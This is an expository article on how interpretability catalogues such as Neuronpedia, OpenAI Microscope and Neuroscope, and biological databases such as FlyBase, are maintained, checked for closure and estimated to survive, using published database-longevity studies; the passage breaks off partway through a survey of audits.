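# Keeping research catalogues running: maintenance, funding and closure in interpretability and biology

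## What a research catalogue is and what upkeep involves

A research catalogue is a browsable collection, now a website, with one entry for each item a field studies. Biologists have kept catalogues of genes and proteins for decades. *Ten Simple Rules for Developing Public Biological Databases* (Helmy, Crits-Christoph and Bader, 2016) reports that two databases appeared in the journal *Nucleic Acids Research* in 1980 and 182 in 2016. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs, acquired catalogues much later, and their entries describe the internal parts of AI models. Researchers in both fields look up entries, link to them and cite them in papers. They can keep doing this only while somebody pays for the servers, repairs the links and corrects the entries.

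### A neuron page and a gene page

Neuronpedia, a public catalogue that the engineer Johnny Lin started in 2023, has a page for the first neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A neuron is a single computing unit of a neural network, and its activation is a number that varies with the input. The page has two short explanations of what this neuron responds to, both written by language models, and they disagree. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5 wrote that the neuron responds to mentions of one particular NBA player and to runs of repeated numerals. Neither explanation has a score, so a reader cannot tell from the page which is more accurate. Readers can also use the page to test the neuron on their own text, generate another explanation, leave comments, and copy a link to paste into a paper.

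Most users of such pages are other interpretability researchers, and some build on the site as well as read it. When Anthropic (2025) released code for tracing the intermediate steps behind a model's output, Neuronpedia hosted the interactive display.

The gene page comes from FlyBase, a database of fruit-fly genetics, and describes *white*, the gene behind the first mutant found in *Drosophila melanogaster*. Mutations in it give the fly white eyes. In the June 2026 release, FlyBase's *Gene* page (2026) for *white* has a short prose summary and 31 terms for what the gene does and where its protein is located. Experiments support 26 of those terms, and the page gives the type of evidence behind each. The page also lists 1,030 alleles (variant forms of the gene), 62,469 fly stocks, 81 links to outside resources and 4,505 references.

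Many readers of the catalogue entry for *white*, a fruit-fly eye-colour gene, use the gene as a marker and are not studying eyes. *Mutation of the white gene in Drosophila has broad phenotypic and transcriptomic effects*, a 2025 preprint, ranks *white* among the most widely used genetic markers in fruit-fly research. A geneticist can attach a shortened working copy of the gene to new DNA before inserting it into a white-eyed fly. Coloured eyes in the offspring then show that the insertion worked.

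### Features, knowledgebases and curation

Single neurons are awkward to catalogue because many of them activate for several unrelated concepts. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) call this a key barrier to interpreting language models. Most of Neuronpedia's entries therefore describe features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, often as directions across many neurons. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to split a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

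Let *z* be the model's activity at one layer for one token (a word or a piece of a word). In GPT-2 small, *z* is a list of 768 numbers. An encoder turns *z* into a much longer list *h* that is sparse, meaning almost every number in it is zero. A decoder turns *h* back into *ẑ*, an approximation of *z*. Training shrinks the difference between *z* and *ẑ*, which Google PAIR call the reconstruction loss, while keeping *h* sparse. Each position in *h* counts as one feature and needs a label. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, the site's staff get many of the labels by giving a language model the text on which a feature was most active and asking for an explanation.

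One such autoencoder, for layer 10 of GPT-2 small, has 32,768 features. Neuronpedia's page for feature 30580 has the label "dimensions and properties of images" and a list of words that the feature makes more likely in the model's output, including "border", "artifacts" and "pixel". The feature is active on 0.151% of tokens. The data behind the page come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or roughly 3.1 million tokens of web text. The site has tens of millions of such entries because even one layer of a small, old model can add 32,768.

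Biologists distinguish between repositories and knowledgebases. A repository, such as GenBank for genetic sequences, stores deposited datasets and keeps them accessible, without necessarily interpreting them. A knowledgebase contains entries drawn from the literature and kept current, usually by expert staff. FlyBase is a knowledgebase and, because it covers one much-studied species, also a model organism database. The difference matters when someone finds an error. *Key challenges for the creation and maintenance of specialist protein resources* (Holliday, Bairoch and colleagues, 2015) points out that users can report errors to the protein knowledgebase UniProtKB through a dedicated mechanism, which GenBank lacks because its purpose is to archive the original data. Neuronpedia doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its *Introduction* describes the site as both a public database and a set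 of free tools for testing ideas about models.

Curation is the continuing work of adding, checking, correcting and linking entries, and much of it consists of small judgements. For example, fly papers do not always specify which variant of the gene *white* the flies carried. FlyBase's curators record such results under a separate entry, "white unspecified", which they use when they cannot determine the allele but the context suggests some loss of function (FlyBase, *Allele* page, 2026). Entries also need correcting when the science changes. Biochemists accepted one mechanism for the enzyme lysozyme for over 50 years, until experiments in 2001 supported a different one. Holliday and colleagues conclude from this case that curators have to keep rereading the literature.

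### Five layers that fail separately

A catalogue that readers see as one website has several parts: the data, the identifiers and links, the site itself, the live computation and the people who run it. Any of these can fail while the others keep working. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* is a mild example, since visitors can browse the features in that release but cannot search them by running the model on new text, because the site's staff have not enabled that function for it.

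The data are the stored files: activations, explanations, images and references. They need storage, documentation that a stranger can follow, and backups that someone has tried to restore. Lin (2025) announced in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that anyone could download the site's public data, then more than 4 terabytes covering 11 models. In autumn 2026, Neuronpedia's home page put the figure above 5 terabytes. Helmy and colleagues also advise keeping old releases so that readers can reproduce results that rest on them. For example, FlyBase listed 33 function terms for the gene *white* in its March 2026 release and 31 in June. One of the terms that disappeared was a prediction, from related genes, that the protein is active in the cell's outer membrane. A note on the June page reports no evidence of the protein there. Anyone who ran an analysis in April needs the March file to repeat it.

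Identifiers tie a claim in a paper to a catalogue entry. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* explains the site's scheme with the example GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB, which combines the model, the layer, the place in the network the activity comes from and the initials of the researcher, Joseph Bloom. A feature's identifier adds its number. FlyBase's identifier for the gene *white* is FBgn0003996. The gene's page also keeps three older identifiers and records that curators merged another gene entry, "enhancer of garnet", into this one. This upkeep matters because readers use identifiers to check claims. When OpenAI launched its neuron catalogue, Microscope, it gave the example of a researcher who claims that unit 4c:447 of an image model is a car detector, built from a wheel detector at 4b:373 and a window detector at 4b:237. A colleague can look at the evidence in seconds if all three links work,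 but otherwise it may not even be clear which version of the model the researcher meant.

A persistent identifier, such as the DOI of a journal article, is a permanent reference to an entry or dataset, but it works only while someone maintains its target. Upkeep means redirecting old addresses, preserving old numbers after a merger and checking links to other sites, which can break when those sites change. Helmy and colleagues also recommend choosing a web address that does not belong to a university, which costs almost nothing at the start and lets the catalogue change institutions without changing its links.

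The website needs hosting, a domain registration, security updates and someone to notice when it goes down. Helmy and colleagues recommend professionally managed hosting over a server in the lab. They also recommend free, popular software, because a stranger is more likely to be able to repair a site that uses it. Some pages may not be worth maintaining. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the site's 2024 launch post, acknowledges that a display for testing one hypothesis becomes less useful once several researchers have evaluated it.

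In live computation, the site runs a model on a sentence that a visitor types in. Biological databases also compute on demand, but running a language model usually requires graphics processors (GPUs), and somebody has to pay for them, keep the model loaded and keep the software compatible with it. Neuronpedia saves the results of searches and similar requests in its database, partly to avoid strain on its GPUs. Lin notes that the server that runs the models is a separate program, so anyone who copies the site can swap in a different one. The server is also an obvious thing to switch off when money is short, since the stored pages remain readable without it.

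A catalogue also needs people to curate entries and answer questions, and they need salaries, or at least a reason to stay. According to Helmy and colleagues, most biological databases come from small labs and depend on students and others in temporary positions. Holliday and colleagues call many specialist protein databases labours of love with little or no dedicated funding. The lack of curators is visible even on pages that otherwise work well. Neuronpedia lists three explanations for neuron 2405 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small: "and or in" from one user, "Sentences about negative news" from another, and one from GPT-4 Turbo about numbers such as ages and counts. None has a score, and nothing on the page indicates which to prefer. FlyBase's page for the gene "enhancer of white-eosin" has no function terms, only an invitation to contribute a summary.

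Even the *white* page has parts that get little upkeep. The staff no longer curate its list of genomic clones, which they warn may be incomplete, and they last reviewed the opening summary in March 2019. An old review date is weak evidence of error, because what *white* does may not have changed. But a recent release date applies to the whole entry, including parts the staff have not reviewed recently, so a reader has to check each part separately.

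### The five states of a catalogue

Which layers still receive upkeep, and from whom, determines the state of the whole.

| State | What a visitor finds | Who provides upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained | Working pages, with new and corrected entries | Staff or volunteers, on every layer |
| Frozen | Working pages that nobody updates | Whoever keeps the site running |
| Limited access | Files to download, but no pages to browse | Whoever stores the files |
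| Moved to a new custodian | The catalogue or its data at another organisation | The new organisation |
| Offline | Neither pages nor an official download | Nobody |

A move, or custody transfer, can combine with the other states, since the new organisation may keep curating the catalogue or may only keep a frozen copy online. A lapse is the end of upkeep, and it leaves a catalogue frozen, reduced to a download, or offline. Part of a catalogue can lapse on its own, as the clone list on the *white* page has. A frozen site is the hardest to recognise from outside, because its appearance doesn't change when upkeep stops.

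Helmy and colleagues advise owners of outdated or unmaintainable databases to switch them off and archive them publicly, in effect preferring limited access over a frozen site. This protects users from stale entries, but it is less helpful to readers who only want to follow a link in an old paper, for whom a clearly dated frozen page would be enough.

### Computed and curated entries

Computed entries come from running a program on a model, so anyone who still has the model, the input data and the code can in principle reproduce them. Curated entries come from experts who read papers and decide what the evidence supports, so replacing them means paying experts to read the papers again. Large catalogues usually hold some of each. For example, in November 2014 UniProtKB had about 89 million entries, of which curators had annotated or reviewed just over half a million, and by 2025 Neuronpedia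 had collected more than 10,000 explanations from its users.

People have recomputed entries like those in Microscope. The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* packages the images that most strongly activate each neuron in one of OpenAI's image models, and *conv2d0 · Channel 0* belongs to a separately built browser for InceptionV1, the model in the car-detector example. OpenAI said that systematically visualising a network can take hundreds of GPU hours. A rebuilt page also has a new address, so links in older papers stay broken unless someone who controls the old address redirects it.

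How far biology's experience applies to interpretability depends a good deal on this difference. Major grants have ended at TAIR, the database for the plant *Arabidopsis*, and at FlyBase, and in both cases much of what was at stake was expert reading. An interpretability catalogue may have less expert reading to lose and more computing to pay for. Both fields still face the practical questions of who should maintain such resources and what happens when nobody does. Holliday and colleagues asked in 2015 who takes on the data when an old resource closes, and conceded that they had no simple answer.

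## Checking whether a catalogue is still alive: the record in interpretability

Someone has to establish that a catalogue has closed before anyone can ask who should take it over. This can be difficult in interpretability, because a small team can stop working on a site without telling anyone. The evidence is scattered across old links, code repositories and remarks in other people's papers, and much of it concerns only one part of a catalogue, such as the code.

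### Five checks

A reader can audit a catalogue with five checks, none of which needs the owner's help.

1. Open the entries that papers link to. A home page can load while the entries behind it fail, so the links should come from published papers. Wait for the images or activations to appear, because the frame of a page may load without them. If a link fails, try another browser and another network, then look for the address in a web archive. The page must have failed some time after the last working copy there.
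2. Look for the last update. The copyright year at the foot of a page is poor evidence, since software often changes it automatically. The newest model in the catalogue and the latest change to its public code are better.
3. Test the download. Fetch one file, open it and check that the documentation explains what each field means.
4. Run the code on a machine that has never run it before, following only the published instructions. Note every account or key it requires.
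5. Look for a closure notice on the home page, in the launch announcement and at the top of the code repository. A missing notice is not evidence that the catalogue is alive.

Each result needs a date beside it, because a site that fails on Monday may work on Tuesday.

It is quick to check whether an active catalogue is still maintained. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects statistics on public code, recorded a change to Neuronpedia's code on April 14, 2026. It also counted 72 open issues, which are unresolved bug reports and requests. That number mostly reflects use rather than neglect, since people rarely file reports about software they have abandoned. Neuronpedia also has a good example of a notice that a page is out of date. In 2023 Lin turned the site into a word-association game in which players explained neurons, and dropped the game in early 2024. Lin then added a note at the top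 of the old announcement, warning that most of it was outdated and directing readers to the new one.

### OpenAI Microscope

OpenAI launched Microscope in April 2020 as a collection of pictures of "every significant layer and neuron" in a set of vision models. The initial release probably had nine models, since OpenAI used that number in both places where it described that release. However, the opening of its launch post mentions eight "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology, and the post gives the number as nine further down. Press coverage also varied. VentureBeat reported nine and InfoQ eight, while The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) has eight in its own text and nine in a quotation from Microscope's website. The models included AlexNet and InceptionV1, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and 2014.

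A visitor first chose a "location" (a part of the network) and then a "technique" (a kind of picture). According to InfoQ, the techniques included synthetic images showing what a unit responds to, photographs that activated it strongly, and plots of its response to families of artificial images. Together, the models had hundreds of thousands of neurons, and according to VentureBeat, the collection held millions of images.

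OpenAI gave three purposes for the site. The first was speed. Researchers could already make the same pictures with Lucid, an open-source library that OpenAI helped to maintain, but Microscope cut the wait from minutes to seconds. The team said this helped it find high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond where a finely detailed area meets a smooth one. The second purpose was to give each neuron a link, so that colleagues could check claims like the one about the car detector and see which of five versions of InceptionV1 a claim concerned. The third was to spare researchers with little computing power from having to make the pictures themselves.

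At launch, OpenAI described Microscope's main value on its website as "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison of the models. In the launch post, it said it planned to add models and techniques "in the coming months". The Next Web reported that the team admitted on the website that making everything work smoothly was harder than one would expect. The main contributors were Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, and Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah also contributed.

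There is little public record of what happened to the site afterwards. The launch post is still online, describes Microscope in the present tense and has no retirement notice. Searches turn up no closure announcement, no repository issue about an outage, no archived copy that dates a shutdown and no user complaint that the site was gone. The public record therefore doesn't show when, how or why Microscope stopped working, or firmly confirm that it has. The launch post's survival isn't evidence that Microscope still works, because the post is on OpenAI's main website and Microscope had its own address. To check, a reader can try a neuron link from a published paper and, if it fails, look for the last working copy of that same address in a web archive.

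The images are legally easier to reuse than the site. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI released them for reuse through Lucid under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone who saved a copy may therefore republish it within the licence's terms without asking permission. VentureBeat did not specify which Creative Commons licence applied, and some forbid commercial use or altered versions, which would limit what a new custodian could do with the images.

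### Neuroscope and the newer models

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, published Neuroscope in 2022. It did for language models part of what Microscope did for vision models. Each neuron has a page showing the text passages that activate it most strongly. For example, neuron 456 in one very small model activates on the word "the" after "love", in what look like comments on craft blogs.

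*DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) described Neuroscope as a database of the top 20 passages for every neuron in 25 models. Four of these were versions of GPT-2, three were Pythia models, and the rest were small research models. Nanda ran each model on between 1.7 billion and 9 billion tokens of text, depending on its training data. Papers describing the site differ even on passage length. *DeepDecipher* gave it as 1,024 tokens, but *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) gave a limit of 2,048. Anyone reproducing a Neuroscope page would have to check the original site or its code.

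The best recent evidence of the catalogue's state also comes from Gerstner and Schütze, who wrote in February 2026 that Neuroscope "is not kept up-to-date with newer models". They still discussed it as an existing website, so it is most likely frozen, meaning online but no longer updated, although opening the pages would be a better check.

Their reason for building a new viewer shows how a frozen catalogue can become less useful while every page on it stays correct. In older language models, a neuron computes one number from its input and passes it through a simple function, so a list of the largest values is a reasonable summary of what the neuron does. Many newer models use gated neurons, which compute two numbers, *x*_gate and *x*_in. In the common variant called SwiGLU, the activation is

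Swish(*x*_gate) × *x*_in, where Swish(*x*) = *x* / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Swish is close to *x* when *x* is large and positive, and slightly below zero when *x* is negative. Each of the two numbers can be positive or negative, which makes four combinations. A positive activation can come from two positive numbers or two negative ones, and the neuron may do different things in each case.

Gerstner and Schütze tested this on neuron 9634 in the last layer of the model OLMo-7B. The neuron's weights had suggested a connection with the word "again". When both numbers were positive, they found no obvious pattern in the text. Both were negative 17.34% of the time, and in those cases the strongest activations came mostly where "again" was a plausible next word, as after "once". A list of the largest positive activations, like Neuroscope's, would not have shown this pattern. Swish of a negative number is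 never far below zero, so products of two negative numbers tend to be small and rarely reach the top of such a list.

The two researchers designed GLUScope so that others could extend it. The website has pages for only a few selected neurons, but the downloadable dataset covers every neuron in the model. Anyone can use the dataset to generate another page without running the model on all the text again, then propose adding it to the public site.

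### OpenAI's neuron explanations and viewers

In May 2023 OpenAI released a catalogue that included written explanations as well as examples. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) described the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation. It then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real values.

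OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* covered all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Most explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had one that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI published the explanations, the activations behind them, a viewer and the code, hoping others would improve on the results.

Some users had problems with the release that a test of whether the files download would not have caught. One reported that the demonstration notebooks, which combine instructions with runnable code, did not work at all, and that six issues had been open since May. The same user complained that the code kept leading back to data on Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, and that there was no demonstration of how to record activations from a model of the user's choice. Another developer rewrote the loading step so that the code would run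 without an Azure account. The release also included files listing which neurons connect most strongly to one another, but according to the instructions, the definition of their format is not in the repository.

Activity on the code then stopped. According to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / openai / automated-interpretability issue stats*, the repository had received 20 issues and 18 proposed code changes by about spring 2025, but none in the preceding year. Lin had submitted seven of the 18 changes, more than anyone at OpenAI. Neuronpedia now distributes its own updated package of the code, *automated-interpretability*, with the warning "Not officially affiliated with OpenAI". The stored files seem to have stayed online after work on the code stopped. A search index captured the paper by Bills and colleagues on OpenAI's Azure storage in June 2026, so OpenAI was apparently still paying for at least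 some of that storage. The viewer is a separate program and has to be checked separately.

OpenAI built two more viewers in 2024. The first was part of Transformer Debugger, a set of tools for investigating why a small language model produces a particular word. Its neuron pages, as Gerstner and Schütze describe them, show examples from several ranges of activation, from the top 0.1% to the bottom half, which gives a fairer picture than the strongest examples alone. OpenAI created the public repository on March 11, 2024, and Ecosyste.ms recorded the last change less than three months later, on June 4. As of spring 2025, the repository had nine open issues, and OpenAI had not marked it as archived, a setting that makes the code read-only and warns visitors. Someone who checked only for that warning would have thought the project was still active.

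The other viewer, from June 2024, displayed sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Willison (2024), a software developer who tried it at launch, found a button that opened a random feature. Feature 5140 seemed to combine God's approval, telling a doctor about prescriptions, and information passed to the Admiralty. According to a note on the site, only 65,536 features were available, although the GPT-4 autoencoder had 16 million.

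There is little later evidence about this viewer. SourcePulse, another service that tracks public code, rated the repository "Inactive" on an undated page, with the last change about a year old. But someone had proposed a change within the previous 30 days, so the code still had at least one interested user. Of all the entries in these catalogues, the GPT-4 pages are the most at risk of permanent loss. OpenAI released the GPT-2 small autoencoders publicly but kept GPT-4 private, so outsiders cannot recompute the GPT-4 pages if the viewer goes offline.

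### Copies and re-creations

Other people found the data from several of these projects useful and copied it, so it now exists in more than one place. An early example is DeepDecipher, which Garde and colleagues built in 2023 at Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. It combined Neuroscope's passages, OpenAI's explanations and the output of a third method, Neuron to Graph, which maps the words that make a neuron activate. Neuroscope served its entries as web pages. DeepDecipher also offered them in a format that programs could read, and added a search function. The team used it to find eight neurons in one small model that responded to "apple". Five concerned the company, two concerned the fruit, and one was ambiguous.

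When DeepDecipher was published, it had Neuron to Graph data for only one of its 25 models, though Garde and colleagues expected to cover all of them "very soon". They also acknowledged that, for lack of time, they had barely tested how usable the tool was. Public sources do not establish whether the site works today. Gerstner and Schütze leave it out of their 2026 survey of neuron viewers, but they may simply not have known of it. The code is public, so people could still run the tool on their own machines if the website were lost, but they would need the data, some of which came from catalogues whose own state is uncertain.

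Neuronpedia has been the more durable successor. Lin started it in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, combining OpenAI's data and code with data from Neuroscope. William Saunders, who had built OpenAI's 2023 neuron viewer with Cammarata, advised Lin informally. GPT-2 small was only one of Neuroscope's 25 models, so Neuronpedia at first covered a small part of what Neuroscope did.

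The copying continued as researchers moved from neurons to features. In January 2024, Lin uploaded OpenAI's first sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small and explored about 325,000 active features in *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*. Neuronpedia later added the autoencoders that OpenAI released in June 2024. Visitors can search this later set by running the model on new text, which they can't do with the first. Neuronpedia's page for one of these autoencoders, *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI*, covers 131,072 features. It directs users to a copy of the files under the account name "jbloom", so they can load the autoencoder even if OpenAI removes the original. More recently, OpenAI worked directly with Neuronpedia to publish data from a new type of model that is easier to interpret.

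OpenAI and Nanda published data that anyone could use, and Lin used it, but there is no sign that either of them formally handed over responsibility for a catalogue. Nobody at Neuronpedia is obliged to keep the old neuron pages, and the site's priorities have already changed once. Gerstner and Schütze note that it is not directly designed for exploring neurons, which is part of their case for a new tool. Several older collections also now depend on one small project, whose founder at first paid the bills personally. The public download reduces the risk of losing them if somebody else keeps a copy.

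Microscope's pictures have also survived through recomputation. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which applied sparse autoencoders to the model, produced new visualisations with Lucent, an independent counterpart to Lucid, after small modifications to Lucent's version of InceptionV1. Photographs are usually chosen because they activate a neuron most strongly, which can give a false impression of what the neuron does, so the study divided the neuron's range of activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images at random from each.

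In 2026 another developer put a new microscope for InceptionV1 on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Each neuron's page shows one synthetic image designed to activate the neuron strongly and the ten ImageNet photographs that activate it most. Each photograph has a crop beside it of the region most responsible for the activation. The developer warns that these pictures are evidence about a neuron, not a definitive label for it. The underlying dataset is also on Hugging Face, so someone else could rebuild the site from it.

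The new microscope covers one of the original nine models and is not an exact replacement for the old one. The software usually starts a synthetic image from random noise, so a new picture may differ in detail from the one discussed in a 2020 paper. A reader looking up unit 4c:447, the supposed car detector, must also find the matching layer name and confirm that both sites use the same version of InceptionV1. Copying the files that earlier researchers saw avoids these problems, but somebody has to do it while the original site is still online.

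The table lists the state of each catalogue, based on the latest available evidence. "Unconfirmed" means that public sources do not show whether the site still works.

| Catalogue | Launch | Owner | Present state | What survives, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope | April 2020 | OpenAI | Unconfirmed, with no closure notice | Launch post on OpenAI's website; recomputed InceptionV1 pages on Hugging Face |
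| Neuroscope | 2022 | Neel Nanda | Probably frozen, from a February 2026 description | Some of the data, reused by Neuronpedia and DeepDecipher |
| GPT-2 neuron explanations | May 2023 | OpenAI | Code inactive by spring 2025; viewer unconfirmed | Paper on OpenAI's Azure storage in June 2026; updated code from Neuronpedia |
| Neuronpedia | Summer 2023 | Johnny Lin | Maintained, with code changes in April 2026 | Working site, public code and downloadable data |
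| DeepDecipher | 2023 | Apart Research | Unconfirmed | Public code that users can run themselves |
| Transformer Debugger | March 2024 | OpenAI | No code changes between June 2024 and spring 2025 | Public code, which reads data from OpenAI's Azure storage |
| Sparse autoencoder viewer | June 2024 | OpenAI | Unconfirmed | GPT-2 small features on Neuronpedia |
| InceptionV1 microscope | 2026 | Independent developer | Online in 2026 | Site and dataset on Hugging Face |

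## Estimating how long a catalogue will last

Very few interpretability catalogues have a documented closing date, so estimates of how long one will last have to rely on fields with more recorded closures, such as biology. The larger surveys of biology databases suggest that about half go offline or stop being updated within roughly ten years. This figure varies considerably depending on which databases the researchers chose and what they counted as active.

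### Going back to the same databases years later

Attwood, Agit and Ellis (2015), in *Longevity of Biological Databases*, followed 326 databases listed in the DBcat directory in 1997 over the next 18 years. More than 60% died and another 14% were frozen, so only about a quarter were still online and up to date. Strecker, Pampel and colleagues (2023), in *Disappearing repositories*, put the combined loss at 75% and add that 7% of the databases had moved to new sites. Most of the survivors were important to the main work of their host institution, which gave them core support. The study's main weakness is that it starts in 1997, so it leaves out databases that opened and closed before then and treats one that was already ten years old the same as a new one.

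A larger sample comes from the annual database issue of the journal *Nucleic Acids Research*. Imker (2018), in *25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases*, identified 1,727 databases that first appeared there between 1991 and 2016. Imker tested the 1,714 that had been on the web, once each, in the winter of 2016–17. A database passed if any of its published addresses still led to it. An address that now opened a university's home page or an online shop did not count.

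Among databases from 2001 onwards, the share still available fell by 3.8 percentage points for each additional year since they first appeared. Because the decline was linear, 43% would remain after 15 years, compared with 56% if 3.8% of the remaining databases were lost each year. Among databases from 1991 to 2001, availability did not consistently fall with age. On average, 39.5% of them were still available, 105 in all.

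Imker offers two explanations for the flattening. Perhaps some of each year's new databases find lasting support, so the number of long-lived ones keeps growing. Or perhaps the field can only afford about 100 old databases at a time, and one has to close before a newer one can take its place. A single round of tests can't distinguish between these explanations, or rule out that databases from the 1990s were different from the start, for example because they had fewer competitors.

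The databases in Imker's sample are probably healthier than average. The journal's editors selected them, and in 2009 threatened to stop publishing new databases from senior authors who neglected an existing one. The test was also easier to pass than Attwood's, since a frozen site counted as available. Imker looked for update dates on 816 working databases that had appeared by 2012, and found them for 434. Many of these dates were recent, but the other 382 databases could have been current or frozen.

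Checking a site only once can make it look closed when it is temporarily down. Kern, Fehlmann and Keller (2020), in *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services*, tested 2,396 services over 133 days, starting in April 2020. Most of these sites run an analysis for the visitor, much like the live computation in an interpretability catalogue. About 90% of the services published in 2019 and 2020 were working, compared with about 50% of those from 2010. Over the 133 days, 31% always worked, 20.6% never did and the rest worked intermittently. On an average day 74% were up, but 79.4% worked at least once, so a check on one day would have wrongly counted about one service in twenty as closed.

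Kern and colleagues emailed the owners of 47 recent services that had been down for two weeks. About half of the services came back, 14 of them within a day, so emailing the owner is worth adding to the checks in the previous section.

All these tests still overestimate how many services work, because a page can load when the service behind it is broken. In *Persistence and Availability of Web Services in Computational Biology*, Schultheiss, Münch and colleagues (2011) tried to use 927 services published between 2003 and 2009. They found 72% at the published address but could confirm that 45% worked. Another 13% failed, and they could not test 33%, for instance because the site provided no example data.

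The newest count, in *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases* (2026), also shows the lowest survival. Nearly half of palaeontology's databases became inactive within five years, which is also the length of many large research grants. Fewer than 15% lasted a decade, and 5% stayed active for more than 15 years. The last two figures may be too low, because a database founded in 2018, for example, has not had time to last a decade and should not count as a failure. "Inactive" also covers sites that are still online but unmaintained. One loss came abruptly, when a cyberattack on Berlin's natural history museum cut off access to NSB, a database of marine plankton fossils that a single expert had maintained on intermittent funding since 1990.

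### Turning a survival figure into a yearly loss

These results cover different lengths of time, so comparing them requires a common measure. The simplest assumption is that a database runs the same risk every year. If *r* is the share lost each year, the share left after *t* years is

S(*t*) = (1 − *r*)^*t*.

About a quarter of the databases in Attwood's sample were left after 18 years. If the same fraction *r* lapses each year, then (1 − *r*)^18 = 0.25, so *r* is 1 − 0.25^(1/18), or about 7.4% a year. The half-life, the time in which half of the databases lapse, is nine years, because halving twice in 18 years leaves a quarter. If frozen databases count as survivors, about 40% were left, and the same calculation gives a loss of about 5% a year.

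| Count | What counted as lost | Share lost | Yearly loss | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwood and colleagues | Offline or frozen | About 75% in 18 years | 7.4% | 9 years |
| Attwood and colleagues | Offline | Just over 60% in 18 years | About 5% | About 14 years |
| Imker, databases from 1991–2001 | Offline | 60.5% in 15 to 26 years | 3.5–6% | 11 to 19 years |
| Kern and colleagues | Front page not working | About 50% in 10 years | 6.7% | 10 years |
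| *The billion-dollar case* | Inactive | Nearly 50% in 5 years | About 13% | About 5 years |

The constant rate is convenient, but the data don't fit it especially well. In Imker's data, losses stop rising with age after about 15 years, which suggests that a database that has lasted that long is safer than a new one. The palaeontology figures suggest a higher risk, since losing more than 85% in ten years requires a yearly loss of at least 17%. Over five or ten years, a yearly loss of 5% to 7% is a reasonable starting point for an established biological database, and 13% is a sensible pessimistic case.

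### Closures in a registry

Strecker and colleagues counted closures in re3data, a registry of research data repositories in every discipline. On January 2, 2023, it had 3,069 entries, and 223 of them had an end date. The team visited each website and removed seven duplicates and 25 entries that did not meet its definition of closed. That left 191 closures, or 6.2% of the registry. A repository counted as closed if its data were no longer accessible at any address, or if its website announced that the service had ended. A repository that had only stopped adding data usually counted as open.

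The team found no reason for 120 of the closures. Among the other 71, organisational causes were the most common, with 37 cases. These included reorganisations at the host institution and repositories whose owners considered their mission fulfilled. Funding cuts accounted for 27 closures, technical trouble for five, hacking or other security incidents for two, and obsolete data for one. One repository is counted twice because it closed for both technical and financial reasons. Funding may matter more than these counts show, because an institution may reorganise to save money.

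Strecker and colleagues found that 84 of the closed repositories had a named successor that took the data, and 23 kept a bare download service. The remaining 90, or 47%, had neither. Their data may be lost, although the search would have missed any transfer that nobody announced.

In three cases, the custodian that took over a collection later closed as well. Two of these collections moved again and are still available, but the third could not be traced further. At least one repository also closed despite a formal promise to preserve its data. BIIACS opened in 2008, committed itself to keeping its data in perpetuity, won a certificate of good practice in 2013, and closed in 2018. Its data are gone from its website, and its persistent identifiers no longer work.

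The registry's 6.2% loss is much lower than Attwood's 75%, but the two percentages measure different things. Attwood and colleagues followed one group of databases for 18 years and counted frozen ones as losses. The registry includes both old repositories and new ones that have had little time to close, and it counts most frozen ones as open. It also started in 2012 and has little information on earlier closures.

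These differences probably don't explain the whole gap. If a registry had added the same number of repositories each year from 2012 to 2022, and 5% of those still open had gone offline every year, as in Attwood's sample, just under a quarter of its entries would have closed by January 2023. That is almost four times the share that Strecker and colleagues found. Either the repositories in re3data last longer than the databases of 1997 did, or the registry misses many closures. The first is plausible because many of the repositories belong to large institutions, and the second because an editor has to notice a closure before recording it.

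Strecker and colleagues could date both the opening and the closure of 158 repositories in the registry. The median age at closure was 12 years, with a range from 1 to 57. This median does not show how long a typical repository lasts, because it leaves out the 2,878 repositories without a confirmed closure, many of which may run for decades. For example, if five catalogues opened in 2010, and one closed after four years, one closed after six, and three are still running, the median age at closure is five years, even though three of the five have already lasted 15 years.

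A proper estimate would include the repositories that are still open, counting each as having lasted at least its present age. At each age when a repository closes, the surviving share is one minus the number of closures divided by the number of repositories open just before then. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated fraction that survive past a given age. In the example, 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5 survive past six years. Young repositories can also be included, since they count among those at risk only up to their present age.

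### Audits of existing lists

Several smaller audits take a published list and check how many of its entries are still available. The share ranges from about half to three quarters, and much of the variation comes from how the lists were compiled.

Carpenter and Altman (2024), in *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions*, looked for 79 databases about the places on proteins where small molecules, such as drugs, can attach. They found that 26 (33%) were completely unavailable. LigBase had not been updated since 2003 but still worked in March 2024.

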